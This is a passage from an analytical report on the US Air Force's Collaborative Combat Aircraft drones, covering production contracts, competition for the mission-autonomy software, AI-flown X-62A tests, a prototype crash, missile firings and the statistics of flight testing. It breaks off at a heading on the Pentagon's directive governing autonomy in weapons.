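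The companies' growing supply chains will also make the program harder to stop. In October 2026 General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help design and build the FQ-42's fuselage (Singsit, 2026, *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work*). *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the aim was to meet the Air Force's sharply higher demand over the next six years. Boeing, which lost the competition to build the aircraft, now benefits if it succeeds. Each new partner gives more workers, and usually more members of Congress, a reason to want the next lot.

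Spirit also has a part in the design, and if it changes the fuselage to make it quicker to build, early and late FQ-42s may differ. Such modest changes are normal, but experience with Global Hawk suggests that they become expensive once the factory is producing parts in quantity.

On the public evidence, the Air Force has limited its potential loss fairly well until about the end of 2027. After that, the limit depends on whether officials are willing to miss their own target.

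### Increment 2 and the gap before it

The Air Force has been more patient with Increment 2, the next generation. It planned to work with more than 20 companies in the early stages, including some that had lost the first competition, and in late 2025 it gave preliminary contracts to nine. It did not name them or say how much it was paying. Up to six designs could go forward, and the current phase, in which companies refine their concepts, could finish by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman effort*).

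The Air Force can afford to fund six designs at this stage because it is paying mostly for engineers' time. Six prototypes would cost far more, and six factories would be unaffordable. Funding only designs lets the Air Force change its plans at little cost, as it has already done. It first imagined Increment 2 as an "exquisite", stealthy and expensive aircraft, but reconsidered after wargames suggested that large numbers of simple CCAs would be more valuable in a Pacific war. If it had ordered the stealthy aircraft in 2024, it would have had to either scrap the design or accept a less suitable aircraft.

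The delay also lets the Air Force learn from Increment 1 before choosing. Its experimental unit is already trying out ways to use both aircraft. But if the concept phase ends in May 2027, the Air Force will choose the Increment 1 software shortly afterward. If officials waited a few more months before cutting the number of designs, they could consider what computer and sensors that software needs. The wait would probably cost little, since the companies would still be working mainly on paper.

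However, a slower Increment 2 leaves a longer gap in production. Increment 1 took 26 months to go from choosing prototype builders to awarding production contracts. If Increment 2 follows the same timetable from May 2027, its production contracts will be awarded in July 2029. Assuming one lot a year, the third lot of Increment 1 would be on order at about that time. The first lots of a new aircraft are also small, and the work might go to companies other than Anduril and General Atomics. Orders for those two could therefore shrink just as their factories reached full speed.

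White raised this problem in March. Given the gap between the two increments, he asked, "would you be better off scaling greater?" Buying more Increment 1 aircraft would keep the production lines busy and the workers in practice, and give squadrons more aircraft before Increment 2 arrives. By September the Air Force had a 500-aircraft target that would achieve this, though Meink's wording leaves it unclear whether all 500 must come from Increment 1. Most will have to come from Increment 1 if Increment 2 production starts only in 2029 or later.

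Buying more Increment 1 aircraft would leave less room for Increment 2. If the fleet stays at about 1,000 and the first increment supplies 500, the Air Force will have committed half of it to designs chosen in 2024, however good the newer ones are. The two increments would also compete for money, both with each other and with a planned Reaper replacement, of which the Air Force also wants 500 by 2032. Taking time over six designs is less useful if there are few aircraft left to buy once one is chosen.

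A smaller order could keep both factories going through the gap. The Air Force would need to buy only enough aircraft each year for them to retain skilled workers and important suppliers. If that were 20 a year from each factory, two years of orders would cost about $2 billion at $25 million per aircraft, compared with $8.75 billion for the 350-aircraft difference between the June and September targets. Neither the Air Force nor the companies have published the real minimum, which may be higher or lower than 20.

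## Buying the mission software separately

If the mission software performs poorly, the Air Force could own hundreds of mechanically sound jets that cannot do their main job. Its chief protection is to buy the software under separate contracts, so it can change software suppliers and keep the aircraft. The Air Force calls this "software sold separately".

A buyer who gets the aircraft and its mission software from one company can usually replace bad software only with that company's help, and at whatever price it asks. Engineers call this "vendor lock". Separate contracts also let companies that do not build fighters compete to supply the software.

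### A plug that the government owns

The arrangement depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard for how mission software connects to an aircraft. In simplified form, the mission software sends a requested heading, height and speed to the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces and sends back data on what the aircraft is doing. If every jet accepts these requests in the same format, one company's software can run on another company's jet.

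The government owns the standard, which matters as much as the technical details. If General Atomics owned it, it could charge rivals to use the standard or change it to suit its own software. The U.S. Air Force says every software company must keep its product compliant with the standard. The Navy, the Marine Corps and U.S. Special Operations Command have agreed to share a baseline for autonomy, the standard and the radio link, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). A company that loses the Air Force contest may therefore find another buyer for much the same product.

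A drawback of splitting the purchase is that no single company is responsible for the whole aircraft. If an FQ-42 running Collins software turns too late and hits another aircraft, Collins can say the jet responded slowly, while General Atomics can say the software gave the command too late. The Air Force then has to work out who is right, which requires good flight records and its own engineers who understand both products.

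### The flights of February 2026

The Air Force long kept the software competition largely secret. In July 2024 officials said five companies were working on mission autonomy but declined to name them, citing security. On 12 February 2026 the service confirmed two: Collins Aerospace, a long-established supplier owned by RTX, and Shield AI, a venture-backed firm founded in 2015. Collins was working with General Atomics, and Shield AI with Anduril.

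Collins's program, Sidekick, had already controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). A person on the ground sent commands, and Sidekick turned them into instructions for the aircraft. General Atomics said the jet carried these out "with high accuracy" but gave no figures. The tasks were probably basic, because a Collins manager told FlightGlobal that the company was concentrating on "aviating and navigating" and would soon turn to more tactical uses.

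The YFQ-44A's mid-air software change, described earlier, took place on 24 February. Anduril told Aviation Week that the two programs were Shield AI's Hivemind and its own Lattice. The Air Force could use this kind of flight to compare suppliers. If two programs fly the same tasks on the same jet within an hour or so, the weather is nearly the same and so are the airframe's quirks, so a difference in results probably comes from the software. Anduril did not say how Hivemind and Lattice compared.

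Two programs flew on the same aircraft in the February flights, but none of the three flew on both prototypes. The flights covered three of the six possible pairings of program and aircraft. The Air Force's plan for a single main supplier requires one program that works well on both aircraft. If Collins wins, its Sidekick program will have to fly the FQ-44 as well as it flies the FQ-42.

Experience on other aircraft suggests that this is achievable. Hivemind has flown on a General Atomics drone, an Airbus helicopter and a Navy target drone, and Collins says Sidekick has flown on three or four systems. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aircraft-buying command, describes a demonstration in which Hivemind flew two target drones under the direction of a simulated F/A-18 fighter. The drones responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached the area the drones had orders to defend. This tested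 the software's decisions on real aircraft, though against opponents with programmed behaviour.

### Six companies, then three, then one

The Air Force awarded the software contracts on 17 June 2026, the same day as the aircraft contracts. It made six companies eligible to compete for orders over six years: Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first round of work on Increment 1.

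| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Three companies start six months of funded work |
| About December 2026 | The Air Force assesses their progress and funds one or two for another six months |
| By summer 2027 | The Air Force chooses one main supplier |
| About mid-2029, if counted from the award | A large fly-off open to the pool, after which the Air Force keeps the supplier or changes it |
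| About mid-2032 | The six-year pool contract ends |

In the first round, the companies must get as close to initial operational capability as they can. The winner must reach it by the end of the second round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By early December 2026, the Air Force had not announced which companies would advance to the second round.

Both aircraft were due to take part that month in Emerald Flag, an exercise that Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* (2026) links to progress on the autonomy software. If officials choose before analysing the exercise, they will do so without some of the best evidence available.

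The software and aircraft schedules have also diverged. In February, Col. Helfrich said the two selections were on the same schedule, with the aircraft decision due by the end of 2026. He may have meant only that the Air Force would narrow the software field, not make a final choice. The Air Force awarded the aircraft contracts four months early and set the final software choice for the following summer.

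The competition already shows some sign of being open. Anduril won a funded place four months after the Air Force named two other software suppliers in February. Shield AI did its earlier work under a contract for maturing technology and reducing risk, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Selected as Mission Autonomy Provider for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, and had to compete again for the production work.

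However, Anduril is in an awkward position because it builds one of the two jets and wants to supply the software for both. It has little commercial reason to help Shield AI's program fly well on the FQ-44. If Anduril wins, General Atomics will have to share technical details of the FQ-42 with a rival. Anduril says separate teams work on its aircraft and its mission software, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. That may protect confidential data, but the teams still share a commercial interest because they have the same shareholders. The February flight is more reassuring because Anduril flew a competitor's program on its own prototype.

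### Paying the full fee only for useful software

The Air Force will license the software and base the fee on feedback from operators and the software's performance in combat. It will pay the whole fee only if the supplier provides a combat capability that matches what Air Force crews need. American contracts call this kind of payment an award fee, because the buyer decides how much to award after judging the work.

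An invented example shows how the rule moves risk to the supplier. Suppose the licence for 150 aircraft costs $100 million, the supplier spends $70 million on the work, and the software has a 0.6 probability of giving crews what they need. With a fixed fee, the supplier makes $30 million whether the software is good or bad. Now suppose the Air Force pays only half the fee for bad software. The supplier still makes $30 million if it succeeds, but loses $20 million if it fails, and its average profit falls to $10 million:

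0.6 × $30m − 0.4 × $20m = $10m

A company that sees this coming will ask for a higher fee. At $125 million, with half withheld for failure, it receives $100 million on average, the same as before:

0.6 × $125m + 0.4 × $62.5m = $100m

So the rule may not save the Air Force any money on average. But it makes the Air Force pay more for good software and less for bad, which gives the supplier a financial reason to improve it. Suppose another $10 million of testing and repairs would raise the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.8. Under a fixed fee, the supplier would spend the money and get nothing back. Under the new rule, the extra work would raise its average income by 0.2 × $62.5 million, or $12.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than the work costs.

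The rule can also make bids more informative. A company that put its probability of success at 0.9 could bid about $105 million and still expect to receive $100 million on average, while one that put it at 0.6 would need to bid $125 million. A low bid would then suggest confidence, but the company might be overconfident, or so desperate to win that it bid low whatever it believed.

The fee rule gives the supplier a reason to do better work, but the Air Force still bears almost all of the loss if the software fails. In the earlier worked example, that loss was $15 million on each jet, or $2.25 billion on 150 jets. Withholding $62.5 million recovers less than 3% of it.

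Much also depends on who judges the software and how. The Air Force did not give the fee, the share at risk or the method for scoring feedback in its announcement. Pilots will notice a drone that drifts out of position or abandons a search, and they can best judge whether it made their job easier. They will rarely notice a fault that causes one mistaken identification in several thousand, so their feedback gives the supplier little reason to look for it. Combat performance can be judged only after the software has been used in war.

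Officials may also hesitate to withhold money from a company whose next update they need. The other five companies in the pool reduce this problem if at least one of them has a program ready to use.

### Whether the competition works as a gate

The Air Force can stop spending on bad work more easily under this arrangement than under the aircraft contracts. It has named a standard, set dates for checking progress against it, and kept alternatives in reserve. It can drop a company in December without cancelling the programme or leaving a factory idle. Helfrich told DefenseScoop that the service could order licences from any of the six companies if that was in the government's interest (*Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*, 2026).

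But picking the best program in a competition is easier than establishing that it is good enough, which a gate requires. Suppose one program completes 95% of its missions and another 85%, and each flies 20. The better one will finish with more successes about 79% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, though, 20 missions are too few to show even a 90% success rate. The Air Force could therefore pick the right winner and still know little about how often it will fail. It has not said whether it would extend the competition or relax the standard if all the programs fell short next summer.

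It also has not published the standard. Helfrich confirmed that Increment 1 is for air superiority, meaning the fight against enemy aircraft (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). That gives a rough idea of what the software must do, but not how often it must succeed or in what conditions. As with the aircraft, outsiders could not tell if officials lowered the standard.

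The Air Force has a reasonable argument for some secrecy, the same one it used when it withheld the companies' names in 2024. A list of what the software must handle would help an enemy work out what it cannot handle. But the Air Force could keep the tactics secret and still publish the number of missions, the required success rate and the date it set them. It could also give DOT&E the full criteria before the results come in.

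The deadline is a more serious weakness. The Air Force said it chose the three funded companies for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". A company with six months to impress its customer will sensibly add tasks it can demonstrate and postpone the long search for rare faults. Its software may then look more complete than a rival's that performs fewer tasks more reliably.

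Helfrich's answer, given in a U.S. Air Force statement, is that crews gain far more from an "85% solution" they can use now than from flawless software that they never receive. He was praising an exercise in which the experimental unit's operators worked beside the officials who buy the aircraft. That arrangement does help, because operators can report faults while engineers still have time to fix them.

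His comparison overstates the case for meeting the deadline, though. The realistic alternative to an 85% solution next summer is a better one in 2028, and some delay is worth accepting if the missing 15% includes the ability to avoid other aircraft. The argument works well for software that sometimes ends a search early, since the pilot can send the drone home, but poorly for faults that a crew cannot anticipate.

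The fly-off, planned for three years into the contract, is the Air Force's other protection against a hasty choice. It would let the service replace the first winner's software on the existing jets after squadrons had used it for a while. By then the first winner will have had about two years of reports from squadrons, while its rivals may have had no CCA work to pay for their engineers. Shield AI is developing its own jet and has Navy work, so it could probably keep its engineers working. A company with fewer customers might let its program fall behind.

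Paying the runner-up to keep flying between 2027 and the fly-off would reduce this problem. In the invented example, even a second licence at the full $125 million would cost as much as five jets, and keeping one team of engineers at work should cost less than that. The Air Force would then have a tested replacement instead of only the right to order one.

A replacement would still need a lot of testing. A-GRA specifies how a program requests a turn, but the FQ-42 and the FQ-44 may need different amounts of time and space to complete it. A program that keeps a safe distance from a wingman on one jet may fly too close on the other. A speaker quoted in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* said that connecting software to older hardware and data links has been harder than creating the AI agents.

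Six mission software companies and two jets make 12 pairings, and every update weakens some of the evidence about each. The Air Force is also running a separate competition for command-and-control software, which adds another product that has to work with the rest. Choosing one main supplier of mission software cuts the pairings to two, which is a good reason to do it, even though it exposes both fleets to the same fault.

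Pilots are part of the combination too. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the US Air Force Warfare Center, said the experimental unit would learn how changes to mission autonomy affect both the drone and the "quarterback", the pilot who directs it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. A pilot who has learned how Hivemind reacts to an order may misjudge how Sidekick will react to it. The Air Force would have to retrain its crews if it changed suppliers, even if the new program connected smoothly to the jet.

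The service responds to concerns about new pairings by saying it has already tried the standard on both aircraft with different companies' software. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* quotes Helfrich as saying this proves "that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The flights support that claim only for installing and running the software. They do not show how many test flights a new pairing needs before a squadron can rely on it. That number will determine whether the Air Force can change supplier in a few months or only in a few years.

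## What flight tests have shown so far

An air force can test mission software before it has a drone by letting the software fly a crewed jet, with a pilot aboard to take over if something goes wrong. The US Air Force was doing this more than two years before its first CCA prototype flew, and it has published more about those flights than about the drones it is now buying.

### Software at the controls of crewed jets

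DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to know whether software trained by machine learning could fly a jet in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The software, called an agent, learns from practice instead of following rules that engineers wrote. For the tests, the Air Force used the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 on which its Test Pilot School has tried out new technology for more than 30 years.

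The agents started in simulators, where they won all five fights against human pilots, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). But they had not yet learned to respect safety limits, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, so the team had to train and test them on the rules as well as on winning. The rules included avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and shooting only in permitted zones with a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

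AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights up to September 2023 (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks in practice combat against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then let the agents attack, and finally had the jets fly at each other nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from colliding. Two pilots were aboard the X-62A to monitor the agents and switch between them, and they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

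Officials declined to say how often the X-62A won. A few months earlier, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, Kendall, then Air Force secretary, had said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", and attributed this to its faster reactions. The test's structure matters because some fights reward quick reactions more than others. DARPA's programme manager said the flights were meant to show that the team could test such agents safely, and they did show that.

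The 21 flights were too few to show much about reliability. Even if the pilots never had to take over from the agents, the earlier formula for successful missions would give 90% confidence only that they would need to on fewer than about one flight in ten. That figure overstates the evidence, because the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight, so no single version flew all 21.

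The dogfights also did not test whether the agents could find the enemy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real sensors, fly in contested conditions or face uncooperative opponents. The agents presumably received the F-16's position over a data link.

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have since filled one of those gaps. In eight flights announced in August 2026, agents used an infrared sensor pod to carry out 27 intercepts, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). The agents steered the jet into position against a T-38 training aircraft, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). If the agents succeeded on every attempt, 27 in a row would show with 90% confidence that they complete this kind of intercept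 at least 92% of the time. That is the best public figure for any American combat autonomy, but intercepts on the same flight share weather and other conditions, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent trials would.

### VENOM and the case for testing this way

There is only one X-62A, but the VENOM programme is converting six ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the first arrived in 2024, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). A kit connects the agent to the jet's controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and the pilot flips a switch to hand over control or take it back.

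Engineers can run one combat scenario 1,000 times in simulation, study how the agent's decisions vary, and recommend changes. They then test the hardware on the ground to make sure no command can break the aircraft or injure the pilot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. The converted F-16s began flying in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in July, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). DARPA wants agents to fight next in groups and beyond visual range, where they will have incomplete information and face conditions unlike those they trained in.

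Testing an agent in a piloted jet lets a buyer learn, without owning a drone, whether the agent flies a real aircraft as the simulator predicted, obeys limits while manoeuvring hard, and finds a real target with a real sensor. The buyer can also count how often the pilot has to step in. Because the pilot can do so before a mistake destroys the aircraft, the buyer can try harder tasks earlier. The method also suits software that changes often. On the X-62A, a safety system that can disconnect the agent lets engineers revise the software and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

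Testing an agent in an F-16 can't show whether a new drone's airframe flies properly or whether an ordinary squadron could maintain the drone. An agent that has learned how an F-16 turns will also need more training before it can fly a lighter aircraft.

The dogfights were a reasonable basis for ordering CCA prototypes, and Kendall said the programme's success contributed to his decision to go ahead. VENOM came too late to inform the production order because an agent first flew one of its jets the month after the Air Force signed the contracts. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who ran the work at DARPA, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it (DARPA, 2026).

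VENOM could still help test the mission software. If its F-16s can run the programs now competing for the CCA, the Air Force could require each program to fly the hardest tasks on an F-16 first, with a pilot ready to take over. Shield AI, one of the three funded competitors, already has some experience of this from its work on the X-62A.

### Airmen take over from the company

The Air Force set up the Experimental Operations Unit in 2024 to work out how ordinary airmen should use the CCA. In April 2026 it gave the unit a YFQ-44A for about a week at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

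Anduril flew the jet to Edwards from its own test site. The airmen then ran its daily flights from a mock forward base with few permanent facilities. They checked the jet before and after each flight, loaded and unloaded weapons, and assigned its tasks. They used a rugged laptop to upload mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Anduril said the work needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training.

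Jensen, the unit's commander, said his people carried out the event "from start to finish", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. That may be true of the flying, but an Air Force photograph from the exercise shows Anduril technicians working on the aircraft with the airmen. Such help is acceptable six months after a first flight, but it means the exercise would not have counted as the operational test that a major programme needs before full production. A week is also too short to show how much work a squadron will have once parts begin to wear out.

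In July the unit took both prototypes to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to practise operating from scattered bases, which would make the aircraft harder for an enemy to destroy on the ground. Airmen refuelled the jets, loaded them with inert missiles, flew them near crewed aircraft and rehearsed missions. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) quotes the Air Force as saying the unit flew "multiple sorties demonstrating reliability and extended range".

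The Air Force did not say how many sorties the unit flew at Creech or how many it had planned. The Pentagon's test office gave more detail on Predator, reporting that it flew only about half its planned hours in the 2000 test. Even if the unit at Creech had planned 20 sorties that week and completed them all, that would show with 90% confidence only that the completion rate was at least 89%. To judge the aircraft, an outsider would also need to know how many flights the unit cancelled, what broke, and how many hours of maintenance each flying hour required.

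More promisingly, the Air Force's own operational testers were at Creech. Brig. Gen. Jesse Friedel, who commands them, said exercises like this let them gather data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". GAO had asked for this kind of early involvement. The testers arrived a month after the production contracts, but their findings could still affect the size of the second lot.

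At Edwards, the airmen directed the jet by laptop. In combat, a fighter pilot is supposed to do it while flying another aircraft and perhaps avoiding missiles. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to an FQ-44 in flight. The test shows that the connection between the two aircraft works. Finding out whether a busy pilot can use it well would take many pilots and much more demanding missions.

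### Why the YFQ-42A crashed

The autopilot error that destroyed a YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026 concerned the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point where it balances. General Atomics had written what Trimble describes as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot, which starts with the motion the aircraft should make and uses a mathematical model to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If the model contains the wrong weight or centre of gravity, the surfaces move by the wrong amount.

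Lift acts at some distance from the centre of gravity, so it tends to rotate the aircraft, and the autopilot has to allow for this. Suppose its figure for the centre of gravity is wrong by a distance d. If the lift is L and the aircraft's resistance to pitching is I, the error in how quickly the nose starts to rotate is

L × d / I

With invented but plausible figures of 40,000 newtons for L, 10 centimetres for d and 16,000 kg·m² for I, the error is 0.25 radians per second squared. After one second without correction, the nose would swing up or down at about 14 degrees per second.

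An autopilot also measures what the aircraft is actually doing and corrects for errors, so it can usually handle a small mistake in the model but may not handle a large one. If the weight is wrong, it may also miscalculate how fast the jet must fly to stay up or how hard it can safely turn. The YFQ-42A had just taken off. At that stage an aircraft is slow, its control surfaces have less effect, and it has little height in which to recover. General Atomics has not said how large the error was, or whether it came from a bad formula or a wrong input.

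Nobody was hurt. The YFQ-44A's exercise at Edwards went ahead the same week, and ground tests of the YFQ-42A continued while General Atomics corrected the software. General Atomics said technical authorities approved the changes after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed on 21 May.

### Whether it should have affected the contract

Col. Helfrich said the response to the crash vindicated his policy of accepting risk in testing to reduce risk in operations. He said the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward" (Breaking Defense, *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*).

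He has a good case about this crash. The program lost one prototype and six weeks. The same fault in a squadron could have grounded every FQ-42 during a war. Testing without a pilot aboard also lets the Air Force take risks that would be unacceptable with the X-62A. But the policy reduces operational risk only if the tests find the faults before squadrons depend on the aircraft. It also sets no limit on crashes, because officials could describe a second or third as failing forward too.

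Officials said the crash had not affected the production award on 17 June, 27 days after flights resumed. That was too little time to show through flight tests that the repair had worked. General Atomics' president had said the new autopilot had flown about 43 times, but he did not make clear whether that count ended at the crash or at his interview in June. If the chance of a crash before the repair had been one in 43 per flight, the company would have needed 98 flights without a crash to show with 90% confidence that the repair had reduced that chance.

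The Air Force must therefore have relied mainly on the engineering explanation, which can be better evidence than a series of safe flights. If engineers can reproduce the crash by running the faulty calculation in a simulator, and show that the corrected version flies normally, they have good reason to think that this fault is gone. But they have learned much less about what other faults remain in such a new autopilot.

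A crash can also leave a decision unchanged without officials having ignored it. Suppose they were 80% confident that General Atomics developed its software carefully. Suppose too that a careful company had a 30% chance of losing an aircraft this early and a careless one a 60% chance. After the crash, their confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67

The Air Force could reasonably place a small first order at either 67% or 80% confidence. Dropping General Atomics would have left it with one aircraft supplier, and it needed FQ-42s to check for more faults.

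The case for ignoring the crash is much weaker for the second and third lots, which the same contracts cover. The Air Force could have made General Atomics' share of those lots depend on a stated number of flights with the corrected autopilot. That would have done the Air Force no harm if the repair was sound, but it has announced no such condition.

### Missiles fired at digital targets

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile, a radar-guided AIM-120 designed to destroy aircraft at long range. A YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile in November. Both tests used simulated targets.

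The Air Force worked up to each firing in steps. The jets first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check the jets' handling with the extra load. Engineers then tested the data link between aircraft and missile and checked that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands exactly. For the July firing, the YFQ-44A took off from Edwards, and Anduril's mission software received the position and movement of the digital target. An operator ordered an attack, and the aircraft fired, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). Under Air Force policy, a human must decide whether to release a weapon.

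Accounts differ on whether the July missile was live. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). It probably had a working motor but no explosive warhead, which would explain both descriptions.

Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target". An AIM-120 normally steers by updates from the launching aircraft at first, then switches on its own radar. A digital target can supply the updates but reflects no radar waves, so Wilsbach probably meant that the missile followed the updates. The test could not show whether the missile would have hit anything.

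The YFQ-42A's firing was harder in one respect, because the missile came out of an internal bay and had to drop through the disturbed air around the open doors without striking the aircraft. The YFQ-44A has no bay and fired from under its wing. General Atomics stresses that an internal bay helps keep the aircraft stealthy, according to Minadeo's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

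After the July firing, White, the general who oversees the programme, said such tests show that CCAs can carry out the steps of a missile launch autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. They show that each jet can do so at least once, but one success in one attempt is compatible, at 90% confidence, with any success rate above 10%. A first shot is useful mainly because engineers can compare it with their predictions of how the missile would separate and how the aircraft would respond. If those predictions were accurate, engineers can place more trust in the model behind them at other speeds and altitudes.

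### Emerald Flag

On 3 December 2026, two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As left Creech for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers showed them landing at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, roughly 1,785 miles away. Neither type can refuel in the air, so the journey gave some public evidence of their range. It was also a useful test of planning, because American aviation rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly.

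Emerald Flag focuses on the networks that connect aircraft and commanders. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that it would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain of steps for a CCA mission, and the drones' first time in an attacking force that mixed older and newer crewed fighters. He expected the drones' part to be small and some of the questions to be basic, such as whether the radio works and whether the pilot's "target" button does what it should. Such exercises are a good way to find faults between systems that work well separately.

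The Air Force had released no results by early December. It told Minadeo that it would provide "limited details" afterwards but would not discuss its test plans or the outcomes it wanted. Outsiders will have little to judge the results against, as with the mission software, whose standard is also unpublished.

### Crash rates, completed tasks and correct targets

Outsiders can make only a very rough estimate of the crash rate, because neither the Air Force nor the companies appear to have published total flight hours for either prototype. The 43 flights on the YFQ-42A's autopilot would total 86 hours if they averaged two hours each. The earlier bound of 3/T applies when no aircraft has crashed, and after one crash it rises to about 4.7/T. For 86 hours, that gives an upper bound of 5,500 losses per 100,000 hours, or one every 18 hours. The real rate is almost certainly far lower, but there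 have been too few flights to prove it.

The crash also makes it harder to show that the loss rate is low. To show that the type loses fewer than 75 aircraft per 100,000 hours, the Air Force would need about 6,300 hours in total with no further loss, instead of the 4,000 it would have needed without the crash. It could argue that the repair created a new autopilot and restart the count from 21 May, but then it could not count the earlier safe flights either.

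The YFQ-44A has had no publicly reported crash, but no flight count is available for it either. Even long flights add hours slowly. At 500 miles per hour, the flight to Florida takes about three and a half hours, so one aircraft type would need more than 1,100 such flights to reach 4,000 hours.

The evidence on completing tasks is better, but most of it comes from aircraft other than the CCA prototypes. The X-62A's agents have fought a human pilot and intercepted a real jet, while the public tests of the CCA prototypes have mostly involved following routes and obeying simple orders. Some of these results may not carry over to the aircraft that squadrons receive. The July firing used Anduril's mission software, so it will be weaker evidence about the FQ-44 if the Air Force chooses software from Collins or Shield AI next summer.

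No public test shows that a CCA would attack the right target. To show this, a test would need at least a real target, a sensor on the aircraft that finds it, and a weapon.

| Test | Real target or opponent | Aircraft's own sensor found it | Missile fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Yes, an F-16 | No | No |
| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Yes, a T-38 | Yes | No |
| YFQ-44A firing, July 2026 | No | No | Yes |
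| YFQ-42A firing, November 2026 | No | No | Yes |

Similar foreign drones have gone further. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that Turkey and Australia both fired missiles from their drones before the YFQ-42A did, and that an Australian MQ-28 hit a target drone with an AIM-120 in December 2025. Hitting a real aircraft tests the sensors and the missile much more thoroughly than a digital target can, but it does not test whether the people and software can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner unless there is something else in the air that they could mistake for the target.

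The Air Force also does not appear to have published results for a CCA under jamming. An enemy could jam the satellite signals the aircraft uses to navigate or the radio link that carries the pilot's orders. Losing the link would be especially serious because a human has to approve each weapon release, so an aircraft without the link cannot fire. Testers need to find out how much jamming the link can withstand and whether, when it fails, the aircraft does something safe and predictable, such as flying to an agreed point, while crewed aircraft are manoeuvring around it.

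There is no public result from a fight between a CCA and a skilled pilot trying to win. The X-62A's opponents had to follow a plan because both aircraft had people aboard. A pilot free to experiment would look for predictable behavior in the software, such as always turning the same way when threatened, and exploit it. The Air Force already has what it needs to try this. It could send experienced F-16 pilots against a CCA with simulated weapons, jam the CCA's radio link, and keep the aircraft at different altitudes to prevent collisions.

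## Human control over the use of weapons

No public test has shown that a CCA would attack the right target, so the Air Force relies on a person to choose it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, governs how much of that choice the Air Force may later hand to software. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Defense Secretary 90 days to update it again and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide.

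### What the directive requires

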